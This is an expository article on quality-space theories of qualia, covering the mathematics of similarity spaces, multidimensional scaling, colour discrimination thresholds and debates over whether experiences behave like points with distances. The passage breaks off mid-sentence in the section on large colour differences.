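# Quality-space theories of qualia: the mathematical structure of experience and how it is tested

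## What does it mean to place experiences in a mathematical space?

A quality space is a mathematical space whose points or regions stand for qualities of experience. Qualities that seem alike lie closer together than qualities that seem different. A quality, or quale (plural qualia), is what an experience, or a part of one, is like for the person who has it, such as the redness of seeing a ripe tomato, the sourness of a lemon or the pitch of a note. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the word "quale" into philosophy in 1866, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Philosophers and scientists have since proposed quality spaces for colour, pitch, taste, smell and pain, and some of them think a quality is nothing more than its place in such a space.

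Much of the appeal of placing experiences in a mathematical space comes from the difficulty of describing them individually. Someone who has to explain what red looks like can do little except point at something red. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that no objective account of conscious qualities is possible, and the philosopher Ned Block holds that words can at best direct readers to an experience they must have for themselves. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) replies that description looks hopeless only to someone who tries to describe qualities one at a time. It is easy to compare them, and almost everyone with ordinary colour vision will agree that red is more like orange than like blue. Such comparisons concern phenomenal similarity, which is how alike two qualities are as experienced, regardless of how physically similar their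 causes are.

### The hue circle

Colour shows why phenomenal and physical similarity need separate names. The wavelengths of visible light run along a line from roughly 400 nanometres at the violet end to roughly 700 at the red end, so violet and red are physically the furthest apart. But they look closer than that, because violet looks slightly reddish and the purples, which mix light from both ends, fill the gap between violet and red. Experienced hue therefore runs in a circle, from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet and then back to red, as Newton noted in 1704. Paßler and Doerig (2024) conclude in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* that a quality space need not mirror any physical space.

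Even where the order of colours and the order of wavelengths seem to agree, the agreement is partly an accident. Orange lies between red and yellow, and a wavelength of 600 nanometres lies between 580 and 620, but the philosopher Austen Clark (2000), in *A Theory of Sentience*, denies that these two facts are connected. Many physically different mixtures of light, called metamers, look the same orange, and there is no clear sense in which all of them lie "between" all the mixtures that look red and all those that look yellow. The same light can also look different at different times. After a while in red light, a person will see a greenish tinge in a light that had none before. By Clark's count, even a simple match between two colours involves at least eight things: the two stimuli, the observer, the observer's state of adaptation, the illumination, the surround, the viewing angle and the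 size of the patch. So the points of a colour space are colours as they appear, and a wavelength can at most serve as a temporary label for one of them.

Paßler and Doerig list different shapes for other senses: a helix for pitch, a tetrahedron for taste and, in an early and disputed model, a prism for smell.

### The mathematical vocabulary

*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) defines a mathematical structure as one or more sets together with relations or functions on them. Such a structure usually also has axioms, which are rules that the relations or functions must obey. For example, the hues red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet could form one such set.

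These six qualities on their own form a *set*, a collection with no relations among its members. Someone who knew only the set would know that there are six qualities but not which ones resemble each other.

An *order* is a relation that ranks things. In a strict order, nothing comes before itself, and if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*. Loudness fits well, because of any two sounds, either one is louder or they are equally loud. Colour does not fit, as *Quantifying the subjective* (Isaac 2013) shows with a rich orange and a pale yellow. The orange is redder, the yellow is lighter, and neither ranking follows from the other. One could rank a colour above another only when it is both redder and lighter, but that gives a partial order, in which some pairs, including these two colours, are unranked. Ordering hues by what comes next on the hue circle does not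 give even a partial order. Red comes before orange, orange before yellow, and so on round to violet, which comes before red. Red would then have to come before itself, which a strict order forbids.

A *metric* assigns a distance *d* to every pair of points, under these rules:

- *d*(*a*, *b*) is never negative, and is zero only when *a* and *b* are the same point;
- *d*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*b*, *a*);
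- *d*(*a*, *c*) ≤ *d*(*a*, *b*) + *d*(*b*, *c*), the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

Suppose the six hues are evenly spaced around a circle, and the distance between two of them is the smallest number of steps from one to the other. Then *d*(red, violet) = 1 and *d*(red, green) = 3. If the same hues are instead arranged in a row by wavelength, *d*(red, violet) = 5. Both distance functions satisfy all the rules, so the rules alone don't determine which one fits experience. People's judgements of similarity may also violate the rules.

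A *topology* describes nearness and continuity without using distances, by specifying which sets of points count as open. The empty set and the whole set must be open, and so must any union of open sets and any overlap of finitely many of them. For example, one topology on the six hues has four open sets: the empty set, the warm hues (red, orange, yellow), the cool hues (green, blue, violet) and all six together. It separates warm hues from cool ones but not red from orange. In the discrete topology, all 64 subsets are open, so every hue is separated from every other.

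Wavelengths form a line, while a continuous range of hues forms a circle, and this difference is topological. Removing a point from the middle of a line leaves two pieces, but removing one from a circle leaves a single piece. No stretching or squeezing turns one into the other, so the difference between wavelength and hue does not depend on how anyone measures distances. Isaac uses colour to illustrate the contrast between topology and metric. Topology captures the fact that orange is next to yellow and blue is not, but determining whether a particular orange is closer to a particular red or to a particular yellow requires a metric.

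The *dimension* of a space is the number of independent values needed to pick out a point. Hue alone needs one, an angle around the hue circle, even though drawing that circle takes a flat sheet. Coloured patches under controlled laboratory conditions need three: hue, saturation (how vivid the colour is) and lightness. Clark warns that this number depends on the sample as much as on colour vision. Isolated coloured lights never look brown, because brown appears only against a brighter surround, and three dimensions cannot describe a blue sky reflected in a brown puddle. The number of dimensions also doesn't determine which dimensions they are. Hue and saturation together describe a plane, but on the standard model of colour vision, the nervous system registers positions in that plane using one axis from red to green and another from yellow to blue, rather than registering hue and saturation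 separately.

An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one matching of two structures that preserves every relation. For example, matching red, orange, yellow, green, blue and violet with 12, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on a clock face keeps every distance in steps the same. An isomorphism guarantees only that the two structures share a pattern, so the hues and the hours need not be alike in any other way. An *automorphism* is an isomorphism of a structure with itself, which means a rearrangement that preserves all the relations. Moving every hue one place round the circle, so that red goes to orange, orange to yellow and violet to red, preserves all the distances. The evenly spaced circle of six hues has twelve automorphisms, consisting of six turns (including the one that moves nothing) and six flips. A strict ranking of the same hues by wavelength has only one automorphism, which leaves every hue in place.

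### Three claims about a quality space

People who construct a quality space may be making any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength. The literature often does not distinguish them.

The most modest interpretation is that the space summarises similarity reports. Such a map can be useful and still reflect the choices of the person who made it. The psychologist Hans Henning assumed six primary odours for his smell prism. Paßler and Doerig recount that he took them from descriptions he and two collaborators had given during a walk through a botanical garden. His subjects then arranged unlabelled odours in lines by similarity, and Henning fitted the results to a solid with six corners. A critic complained in 1927 that no statistical test supported the six, and researchers still dispute how many dimensions smell has. The prism may well summarise how Henning's few subjects arranged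 the odours, but this does not show that the experience of smell has that structure.

A bolder claim is that the space describes real relations among experiences, which would hold whether or not anyone reported them. Paßler and Doerig treat reports as a proxy for those relations, and the proxy can fail. A person under pressure may give similarity ratings that misrepresent what he sees. A patient who is fully paralysed but awake may give no ratings, though red presumably still looks more like orange than like blue to her. The mathematics may also contain structure that the experience lacks. Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, finds that existing quality spaces mix structure from experience itself with structure from mathematical convenience and laboratory procedure. For example, an experimenter can count the just noticeable differences between two colours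 and call the total a distance, but Kleiner points out that nobody experiences two colours as a certain number of steps apart.

Structuralism about qualia goes further, holding that a quality consists only of its relations to other qualities, or at least that these relations are all anyone can know of it. Clark defends a strong form. He argues that "orange" can be defined only by its place among the other colours: it lies halfway from red to yellow and resembles both more than it resembles turquoise. "Red", "yellow" and "turquoise" are defined in the same way, all at once. He grants that orange does not seem like a relation, but points out that the weight of a bag of groceries does not seem like one either, even though it depends on other bodies and is slightly lower at high tide. Lee and Fink, in *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, distinguish two positions. Methodological structuralists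 hold that science can tell us only about the structure of consciousness, while ontic structuralists hold that consciousness is nothing more than structure.

One can accept that experiences stand in real relations and still reject structuralism, the view that a quality is nothing more than its place in those relations. Automorphisms, the mappings of a space onto itself that preserve its structure, make the difference precise. Kleiner argues that structure can single out each quality only if the space has no automorphism except the one that leaves everything in place. An evenly spaced hue circle fails this test because its distances don't distinguish red from green. Real colour experience is less regular. Yellows tend to look lighter than blues, and the best available models of colour space are so uneven that they may have few symmetries or none, which matters for the puzzle of whether two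 people's colours could be swapped without anyone noticing. But even a space with no symmetries would show only that each quality has a unique place, just as each seat in a theatre has a unique row and number but is more than that label. A structuralist will reply that we can say what more there is to a seat, but nobody has managed to say what more there is to a quality.

### From Fechner to the structural turn

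Kleiner and Ludwig date attempts to represent experience mathematically back to at least 1860, when the German physicist Gustav Fechner published *Elements of Psychophysics*. Fechner built on the work of his mentor Ernst Weber, who had asked people to compare weights and recorded the smallest difference they noticed. With the forearm resting on a table, they noticed a change of about one part in thirty; when they could lift the weights, about one in forty. Within each condition the just noticeable change Δ*S* was a roughly constant fraction of the starting stimulus *S*, so that Δ*S*/*S* = *k*. Fechner then assumed that every just noticeable difference is an equal step in sensation. Adding up the steps gives

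*I* = *c* log(*S*/*S*₀),

where *I* is the intensity of the sensation, *S*₀ the weakest stimulus a person can detect and *c* a constant. If this is right, doubling a stimulus adds the same amount of sensation whether the stimulus was faint or strong.

Isaac calls the assumption of equal steps an arbitrary convention that no experiment could test. Dzhafarov and Colonius (2011), in *The Fechnerian Idea*, show that Fechner derived his law in two mathematically valid ways from the principle that the subjective dissimilarity of two stimuli depends on their ratio. This is compatible with Isaac's criticism, which concerns the assumptions and not the mathematics. Fechner wrote that he had measured "not the sensation itself" but the stimuli that produce equal sensations or equal differences between them.

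His method needed sensations that vary in one direction, such as loudness or brightness. Researchers had already found that a line could not represent colour. In the eighteenth century, Tobias Mayer of Göttingen put yellow, red and blue at the corners of a triangle, with their mixtures inside, and stacked lighter and darker triangles above and below it. The philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart, who encountered Mayer's ideas at Göttingen, argued in 1834 that we learn the structure of colour by following transitions from each sensation to similar ones, and that only experience could show whether a third dimension was necessary. Isaac observes that Herbart's procedure could reveal at most a topology. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz later produced the first metric of colour space based on measurement.

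The American philosopher Nelson Goodman developed the subject's logical tools. His first book, *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), grew out of his 1941 dissertation, *A Study of Qualities*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman’s Aesthetics*. Goodman saw that failures of matching can show how qualities are ordered. If *x* looks the same as *y*, and *y* the same as *z*, but *x* and *z* look different, then *y* belongs between them. In *Topology of Quality*, a chapter of the book's later edition, Goodman (1977) called the problem of ordering qualities primarily mathematical and thought his calculus might also serve to order elements of any other kind.

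In his earlier book, *Sensory Qualities* (1993), Clark combined Goodman's logic with the methods of experimental psychology and argued that together they could explain qualities in non-qualitative terms. On his account, judgements of similarity give the number of dimensions, neurophysiology identifies what the dimensions are, and a quality is a region in the space. Thompson (1995) admired the book in a review but made two criticisms. The first was that experimenters derive a quality space from perception in a particular setting, and a different setting can yield a different space. For example, the dimensions that suit the colours of surfaces may not suit colours seen through an opening. The second was that Clark never squarely addressed whether a person could understand a quality completely without having had the experience. Rosenthal developed a rival approach from 1991 onwards, based on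 which stimuli a person can tell apart.

For some time, only specialists took an interest in this approach. In 2024 Kleiner saw early signs of what he called a structural turn in nearly every field that studies consciousness, and a year later Rosenthal wrote of a "striking surge of interest" in quality spaces. The interest comes partly from dissatisfaction with existing theories. Kleiner cites a list of 39 theories of consciousness, and most theories of this kind address only whether a person is conscious of a given thing. They do little to explain why seeing red or smelling coffee feels the way it does. A theory that had to yield a whole structure would face many more constraints, so its errors would be easier to detect. Kleiner knew of only two theories that define such a structure, and neither had yet produced one of the spaces that psychologists have measured independently.

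Kleiner also hopes that quality spaces will improve how experience is measured. A verbal report carries very little information compared with the experience it describes. But with a good quality space, a researcher might recover a great deal about an experience from a few simple responses, much as a hiker with a map can find her position from the angles between three landmarks.

The most ambitious hope is to explain why a particular kind of brain activity goes with one experience and not another. In *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness*, Lee-Youngzie, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) object that a correlation between the two leaves this unexplained. They propose to look for a structure-preserving map from the relations among experiences to relations among brain states, though Kleiner doubts that such a map would explain anything. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues also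 point out that "structure" in this literature can mean either the relations between separate experiences, such as red now and orange later, or the arrangement of parts within a single experience, such as the places in a visual scene. The hue circle and most of the other measured spaces are structures of the first kind.

Kleiner admits that it is uncertain how far this approach will reach. Constructing a full quality space for a single sense might take years, and nobody yet knows whether the feeling of being a self or the awareness of other minds has a structure that these methods could capture.

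## How is a quality space built from people's judgements?

Researchers build most quality spaces by multidimensional scaling. They start with a table of how dissimilar people find various stimuli, and a computer searches for an arrangement of points whose distances match the table. The researchers choose the stimuli, the questions and the number of dimensions, and each choice affects the result.

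### Collecting the judgements

The stimuli have to be repeatable. To judge whether a purple is more like a blue or a red, a person compares the purple with each, and Clark points out that this works only if it is the same purple both times. People also answer the same question differently on different occasions, so experimenters repeat each question and record how often they get each answer.

Experimenters can ask people whether two stimuli differ at all. The answers give just noticeable differences, like those Weber measured for weights. This method works for colours that are nearly the same, but it doesn't directly measure how far apart red and green are, because most people can easily tell them apart. Experimenters can also ask people to rate the dissimilarity of every pair, say from 0 to 10. These ratings can go straight into a table, but one person may give a 6 to the same perceived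 difference that another rates a 4.

Many experimenters therefore show three stimuli at a time and ask which of two is more like the target, or which is the odd one out. People often find it easier to judge relative similarity than to give distances, according to *Revealing the Basis* (2018), a paper on recovering positions from such comparisons. But a hundred colours make 161,700 trios, compared with 4,950 pairs, so experimenters usually present only a fraction of the trios. An odd-one-out choice also identifies only the closest pair. Someone who picks blue from red, orange and blue has indicated that red and orange are the most alike, but not which of them is closer to blue. A researcher can turn these choices into a table by counting how often people kept each pair together.

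### An example with four hues

Suppose that the judgements of four hues, after averaging and rescaling, give this table of dissimilarities:

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Green | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |

Neighbours on the hue circle differ by 1 and opposites by about 1.41. No line can reproduce these numbers. If yellow is 1 away from red and green is 1 away from yellow, then green is either 2 away from red or in the same place as red, but in the table they are 1.41 apart. In a plane, all four hues fit at the corners of a square, with red at (0, 0), yellow at (1, 0), green at (1, 1) and blue at (0, 1). The sides have length 1, and by Pythagoras's theorem the diagonals have length √2, or about 1.41.

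Real judgements never fit perfectly, so researchers need a measure of the misfit. The usual one is stress, which comes from Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*:

stress = √( Σ(*d* − *t*)² / Σ*d*² )

Both sums run over all pairs of stimuli. For each pair, *d* is the distance between the two points on the map, and *t* is the target distance. In the simplest version, *t* is the pair's entry in the table. A stress of zero means a perfect fit. The computer starts from some arrangement, moves the points slightly in directions that lower the stress, and repeats this until no small move helps.

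The square has a stress of zero. On a line, the lowest possible stress is about 0.38. One arrangement with that stress has red at 0, yellow at 0.59, green at 1.41 and blue at 2. Both pairs of opposites are then the right distance apart, but red and blue are 2 apart instead of 1.

A second dimension therefore removes all the misfit, so a third cannot improve the fit. With real data, the lowest achievable stress tends to keep falling as the researcher adds dimensions, partly because the extra ones absorb random errors in the judgements. Researchers commonly stop adding dimensions when the improvement becomes small. A stricter method is to check how well each map predicts judgements that were left out of the fitting. The computer program can also stop at a poor arrangement because no small change improves it. *Revealing the Basis* reports that such programs often struggle to find the best arrangement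 even when the comparisons are perfectly consistent and the number of dimensions is correct.

The result also depends on what kind of distance the researcher assumes. Suppose people had judged opposite hues to be 2 apart, the number of steps between them around a circle of four. No arrangement with straight-line distances would fit those judgements, in any number of dimensions. Yellow and blue would each have to lie exactly halfway between red and green, so they would coincide, but the table would put them 2 apart. The same dissimilarities obey all the rules for a metric and fit a circle perfectly if the researcher measures distance along its edge.

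### Using only the order of the dissimilarities

Nobody knows whether a rating of 6 stands for twice as much dissimilarity as a rating of 3. Kruskal complained that most earlier methods were vague about how distances should correspond to dissimilarities, and proposed that only the order should matter. The more dissimilar two things are, the further apart their points should be. This is called ordinal, or nonmetric, scaling. In *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, Meulman credits two 1962 papers by the psychologist Roger Shepard with starting its development. The formula for stress stays the same, but the targets are now the numbers that come closest to the distances on the map without ever decreasing as the judged dissimilarity increases.

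With only four hues, the order of the ratings without their sizes is too little to make a map. The order in the table gives only one fact, that opposites are more dissimilar than neighbours. This is still enough to rule out a line. The two hues at the ends of a line are further apart than any other pair, so they would have to be opposites, say red and green, with yellow and blue between them. If yellow is nearer to red than blue is, then blue is further from red than from yellow. But blue is red's neighbour and yellow's opposite, so it should be further from yellow.

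In a plane, however, any rectangle now fits as well as the square, because a rectangle's diagonals are longer than its sides. The rectangle can be so long and thin that red almost coincides with yellow, and green with blue. A program that allows ties could merge each pair, put the two resulting points on a line and report a stress of zero. When there are few stimuli, then, low stress is weak evidence that the arrangement is right.

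Adding more hues removes most of this freedom. If someone judges *x* to be more like *y* than like *z*, then *x* must lie on *y*'s side of the line midway between *y* and *z*. Each extra hue adds more of these lines, so the region where *x* could be gets smaller. For points on a sphere, Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove that order comparisons determine the arrangement, up to rotation and reflection, as the number of points grows without limit. With any finite number, the points can still shift somewhat without changing any of the comparisons. Psychologists had used ordinal scaling for decades before mathematicians proved the corresponding result for ordinary flat space.

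Some freedom remains in flat space however many points there are. *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (2015) describes it as the set of transformations

*f*(*x*) = λ*R*(*x*) + *b*,

where λ is a positive number that rescales the map, *R* rotates or reflects it, and *b* shifts it. None of these affects which of two distances is greater. So order judgements cannot determine how big a colour map is or which way up it goes, and its horizontal and vertical axes need not correspond to anything in experience. The proofs also assume that the comparisons are free of error and really come from points in a space of the chosen kind. Human judgements may satisfy neither condition.

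### Clark's construction

Scaling places stimuli on a map, but it does not determine when two stimuli present the same quality. In *Sensory Qualities*, Clark holds that a match between two colours is not enough, because one may match a third colour that the other does not. He therefore requires what he calls global indiscriminability. As Thompson explains, two stimuli are globally indiscriminable if no third stimulus can be told apart from just one of them. Suppose two oranges look the same side by side, but a slightly redder orange looks different from only one of them. On Clark's definition, the two oranges present different qualities.

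This explanation of orange still relies on a sample that people already see as orange. Clark can drop the sample once multidimensional scaling and neurophysiology have given orange its own region in the space.

Clark also argues that the space reveals something about the perceiver's internal states. If the colours someone can tell apart vary in three independent ways, the internal states that let her do so must also vary in at least three ways, because information lost along the way cannot be recovered later. He compares this to a telephone switch, which cannot connect six people with only four wires. The physicist Thomas Young reasoned in this way in 1801. Scientists already knew that a mixture of three suitable lights can match any coloured light, and Young inferred that the eye contains three kinds of colour receptor, which were later identified as the three classes of cones. The argument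 sets only a minimum, since the internal states could have further structure that doesn't affect what she can tell apart.

### Rosenthal's construction

Rosenthal doesn't want the theory to rest on judgements of similarity. Orange is clearly more like red than like green, but he doubts that we even know how to think about many other comparisons, such as whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. He also cites experiments in which people matched colours more slowly and less accurately when told to attend to how the colours looked to them than when told to match the objects' own colours. And an experimenter controls which stimulus a person gets, but has no independent way to check which quality it produces.

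Rosenthal's construction uses only discrimination. An experimenter starts with any colour and changes it physically until a person can just tell the difference (in practice, until the person notices it on some fixed percentage of trials). The experimenter repeats this from each new colour, in every direction, until a further change produces something the person cannot perceive at all, which marks a boundary of the space. Rosenthal argues that two stimuli can be discriminable only if they produce different mental qualities, so the map of discriminable stimuli is also a map of the person's qualities. How similar two qualities are depends on the number of just noticeable differences between their stimuli.

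Rosenthal accepts that nobody would build a space this way, because it would take far too long. He regards multidimensional scaling as a useful shortcut and his own procedure as the account of what the space is. Since sets of indistinguishable stimuli can overlap, he represents qualities by tiny regions instead of points. *Modeling Mental Qualities* gives another reason to use regions. Something red at the edge of vision may look red without looking any particular shade, and no single point in a standard space corresponds to such an imprecise quality.

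Because people can discriminate things without being aware of them, this method also leads Rosenthal to say that mental qualities can occur unconsciously. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, he acknowledges that the most widely accepted view is that consciousness is built into every such quality. His evidence against this view includes experiments reported by Diana Raffman, in which people judged slightly different colours to be identical but still registered the difference when they had to match them. It also includes work by Arnaud Beauny and colleagues, in which people could consciously detect extremely brief images but not identify them. When forced to guess, they identified the images well above chance. Rosenthal concludes that conscious qualities have unconscious aspects, and that some qualities are wholly unconscious.

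Critics could reply that non-mental brain processes explain unconscious discrimination. Rosenthal answers that such processes could then explain conscious discrimination equally well, which would leave conscious qualities with no role in it. But this would be a problem only for someone who is sure that qualities do the discriminating. The experiments show that people can discriminate more than they can report, but counting the unreported part as a quality requires a further argument. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, denies that there are any mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives them. If a quale is what an experience is like for the person who has it, an unconscious mental quality is not a quale.

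### Where the two spaces could differ

The experiments that Raffman reports show one way in which the two constructions could produce different spaces. Rosenthal's space would have two places for the two colours, because the person's matching distinguishes them, while a space built from the person's judgements of how the colours look would have only one.

Counting just noticeable differences and judging relative similarity could also give different distances. Suppose that the stretch of colour from red to orange looks as long as the stretch from green to blue, but people can notice smaller changes in the first, so it contains 20 just noticeable differences and the second only 10. Rosenthal's count would make the first stretch twice as long, while judgements of relative similarity would make them equal. Clark rejected such counts because the distance between barely distinguishable stimuli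 varies. Rosenthal agrees that it varies, but maintains that there is no other measure of similarity.

Clark and Rosenthal also disagree about what makes a quality the one it is. Clark defines orange by its relations to all the other colours, whereas Rosenthal defines it only by its relations to the neighbours from which it is barely distinguishable. If someone lost the ability to see blues and greens, Clark would have to redefine her orange, but Rosenthal would not.

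Rosenthal's method is easier to use with animals, because an experimenter can train them to respond to small differences. Clark suggested that animals could reveal relative similarity as well. If an animal has learned a response to one stimulus and also gives it to a second but not to a third, then the first is more like the second than it is like the third. Rosenthal objects that this relation would leave many stimuli unconnected and that different responses would probably give different results.

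### Measuring colour thresholds

Counting the just noticeable differences between any two colours requires knowing the threshold, the smallest detectable difference, at every colour and in every direction. Researchers long considered measuring all these thresholds impractical, even for colours of equal luminance, which form a plane. Two numbers specify the starting colour and two more specify the comparison, so the experimenter has to explore a four-dimensional space.

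Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, did this for one such plane with eight participants. On each trial, three blob-shaped objects appeared on a screen for one second, and the participant had to pick the one whose colour differed from the other two. Guessing would give 33.3% correct, and the team defined the threshold as the colour difference at which a participant got 66.7% correct. Each participant did about 6,000 trials for the main measurement. For most of these, a computer chose the most informative pair of colours as the experiment progressed. The team then fitted a model that assumes the random noise in a person's perception changes smoothly from one colour to the next, so every trial also provides information about nearby colours.

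The model was tested with another 6,000 trials per participant, which measured the threshold conventionally at 25 colours, in one direction each. For each participant, the model's estimates agreed with the conventional ones within the margins of error at 22 or more of the 25 colours. The average correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.84. The model slightly overestimated low thresholds and underestimated high ones.

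Thresholds were smallest near the background grey and increased with distance from it. Around each colour, the just-detectable differences formed a rough ellipse, usually with its long axis pointing towards grey. People are therefore worse at noticing a change towards or away from grey than a change at right angles to it that covers the same distance in the plane.

These measurements make it possible to test an idea that goes back to Fechner, that a large difference is the sum of many small ones. If so, the distance between two colours is the number of thresholds along the route that crosses the fewest, and this route need not be straight. The straight route between red and green, for example, passes near grey, where thresholds are small, so it crosses many for its length. A detour might cross fewer, but parts of it would run at right angles to the direction of grey, and people notice smaller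 changes in that direction. Working out which effect is stronger requires the full set of thresholds. Even then the answer is provisional, because the shortest route between two equally luminous colours might pass through lighter or darker ones. Hong and colleagues think that measuring all three dimensions is now feasible.

However, adding up thresholds may not predict how different two very different colours look to people. A threshold depends on how large a change is compared with the noise in a person's perception. If the noise doubles in one part of colour space, the threshold doubles and the number of thresholds across that part halves, even if the colours look as different as before. The model of Hong and colleagues attributes all variation in thresholds to noise, but they point out that discrimination data alone cannot distinguish it from a model with constant noise and uneven spacing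 between colours. Earlier studies also found that judgements of large colour differences do not behave like straight-line distances, and Hong and colleagues accept that thresholds may fail to predict such judgements.

Small and large differences appear to be at least related. Researchers developed the standard colour-difference formulas to describe differences well above threshold, but the formulas can also predict the shape of the threshold ellipses. The 1976 version, still widely used, did this badly, but the 1994 and 2000 versions came much closer.

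### Pitch, taste and smell

Colour is the easiest case, because experimenters can vary it continuously and they agree on three dimensions for simple patches. Pitch also varies continuously, but a line cannot show that notes an octave apart sound alike although one is much higher. Paßler and Doerig mention a helix, which shows this by making each octave one turn, so that a note lies directly above the same note an octave lower. Tones also differ in timbre, which is what makes a violin and a flute sound different on the same note. In *A common perceptual space for harmonic and percussive timbres*, Lakatos (2000) had musicians and nonmusicians rate the similarity of three sets of instrument sounds. In all three sets, scaling revealed two main acoustic factors, rise time (how quickly a sound builds up) and centroid (the average frequency of its energy). Musicians and nonmusicians did not differ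 significantly in how much weight they gave each factor.

The tetrahedron for taste has sweet, sour, salty and bitter at its corners. Four equally dissimilar things need three dimensions, just as three need a plane. If umami, the savoury taste of broth, is a fifth basic taste and equally unlike the other four, the space would need a fourth dimension. The shape therefore depends heavily on which tastes the researcher includes.

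The quality space for smell is the least settled, although Paßler and Doerig describe better ways of collecting and analysing similarity ratings than Henning had for his prism. Rosenthal's procedure does not obviously help, because it requires changing a stimulus by the smallest possible amount. An experimenter can do this with the proportions of a mixture, but cannot change a molecule slightly in every direction.

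## Do experiences behave like points with distances between them?

Multidimensional scaling will produce a map from almost any table of judgements, so a map does not show that the judgements behave like distances. In a metric, the distance between two points is zero only if they are identical, is the same in both directions, and is never greater than the total distance through a third point. The psychologist Amos Tversky argued against all three rules in *Features of Similarity* (1977), and later colour experiments have raised further problems.

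### Zero distance

People recognise some identical pairs as identical more reliably than others. Tversky also pointed to recognition experiments in which people mistook an item for one particular other item more often than they identified it correctly. If such answers measured distance, some items would be further from themselves than from another item.

A defender of metric spaces can blame memory and guessing for these errors. Goodman's observation that two colours can match a third without matching each other is harder to dismiss. If matching meant a distance of zero, the triangle inequality would put those two colours at distance zero as well, so they would also match. The defender has to allow a small distance between matching colours, and so accept that colours can differ in quality even when a direct comparison reveals no difference.

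### Asymmetric judgements

Tversky's best-known evidence against symmetry concerns countries. People preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than that China is similar to North Korea. In general, they compared the less prominent item to the more prominent one. He also found asymmetries with geometric figures, but many of his items were concepts. Someone comparing two countries can draw on anything she knows about them, and "*a* is like *b*" gives *a* and *b* different roles in the sentence. Asymmetries that arise from such knowledge or wording are weak evidence about how similar two patches of colour look.

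But perception is sometimes asymmetric. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* (Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues, 2025) cites repeated findings of asymmetric judgements about colours, faces and objects. In one experiment, Epping and colleagues showed people pairs of patches in nine colours, one patch after the other, and found that the rated similarity depended on which colour came first. Most studies could not detect this effect. Researchers often test only one order to avoid doubling the number of trials, and those who test both often average the two ratings because the usual scaling programs need a symmetric table.

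The simplest reply is that the asymmetries come from response bias. Suppose a rating is the sum of a symmetric similarity and a bonus *r* that depends only on the colour shown second. The asymmetry between *a* and *b* is then *r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*), and the underlying distances can still be symmetric. This version is testable, because the asymmetry between red and yellow would have to equal the one between red and orange plus the one between orange and yellow. Polk and colleagues found some independent support for bias in 2002, when they induced asymmetries between simple perceptual stimuli just by showing some more often than others.

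A defender can also appeal to context. Looking at the first patch alters the eye's adaptation, so the second patch may look different from how it would have looked first. The two orders would then involve different pairs of experiences, and distance could be symmetric within each pair. A defender can also change how distance produces similarity, as Carol Krumhansl did in 1978 when she proposed that similarity also depends on how crowded the space is around each item. Tsuchiya and colleagues call such modifications "arguably *ad hoc*". They are flexible enough that a single asymmetric pair is weak evidence against a metric, though a consistent pattern across many pairs is stronger.

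Researchers can test symmetry without assuming that ratings are numbers on a scale. Suppose someone judges that *a* is more like *b* than like *c*, that *c* is more like *a* than like *b*, and that *b* is more like *c* than like *a*. If dissimilarity were symmetric, *ab* would be smaller than *ac*, *ac* smaller than *bc*, and *bc* smaller than *ab*, which is impossible. Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2023), in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, develop methods of this kind that use only the order of the dissimilarities. These methods can also test whether judgements fit a branching tree instead of a continuous space.

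### The triangle inequality

Tversky's counterexample to the triangle inequality was an illustration, not a measurement. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The obvious reply is that the basis of comparison changes from one pair to the next. The three countries satisfy the inequality if they are judged by location alone or by politics alone. The basis could also change with colours, if people compared one pair mainly by hue and another mainly by lightness.

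Ratings alone can hardly refute the triangle inequality, as Tversky recognised. Suppose people rate the dissimilarities among three items as 2, 3 and 9. These ratings violate the inequality because 9 is greater than 2 + 3. But adding 4 to every rating gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy it because 13 equals 6 + 7. Nobody knows where the true zero of a rating scale lies, so a defender of the inequality is free to add the 4.

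Testing the inequality therefore requires a further assumption. In 1982, Tversky and Itamar Gati assumed that distances add up along a single attribute, such as size, and reported violations of the inequality for stimuli whose attributes people can easily attend to separately. But experiments on colour have since cast doubt on that assumption.

### Large colour differences

For over a century, colour scientists have mostly treated colour space as Riemannian. In a Riemannian space, the scale can vary with place and direction, but the distance between two points is always the length of the shortest route between them. So if *B* lies on the shortest route from *A* to *C*, the distance *d*(*A*, *C*) must equal *d*(*A*, *B*) + *d*(*B*, *C*).

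In *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space* (2022), Bujack, Teti and colleagues concluded that people see a large colour difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences along the way. They call this effect diminishing returns. Online participants saw three greys in a row and chose whether the left or the right one differed more from the middle one. Each participant saw at most 70 of the 320 triads, and each triad received 200 to 350 answers. The middle grey had a lightness of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 on a standard scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The other two, one darker and one lighter, were up to 30 units away from it, and one was 2.5, 5 or 10 units farther away than the other.

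Diminishing returns would make such choices harder when both differences are large. For example, suppose that the perceived difference is the square root of the difference in lightness. Differences of 2.5 and 5 would then look 0.65 apart, and differences of 27.5 and 30 only 0.23 apart. Teti, Turton and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, describe a model for testing this:

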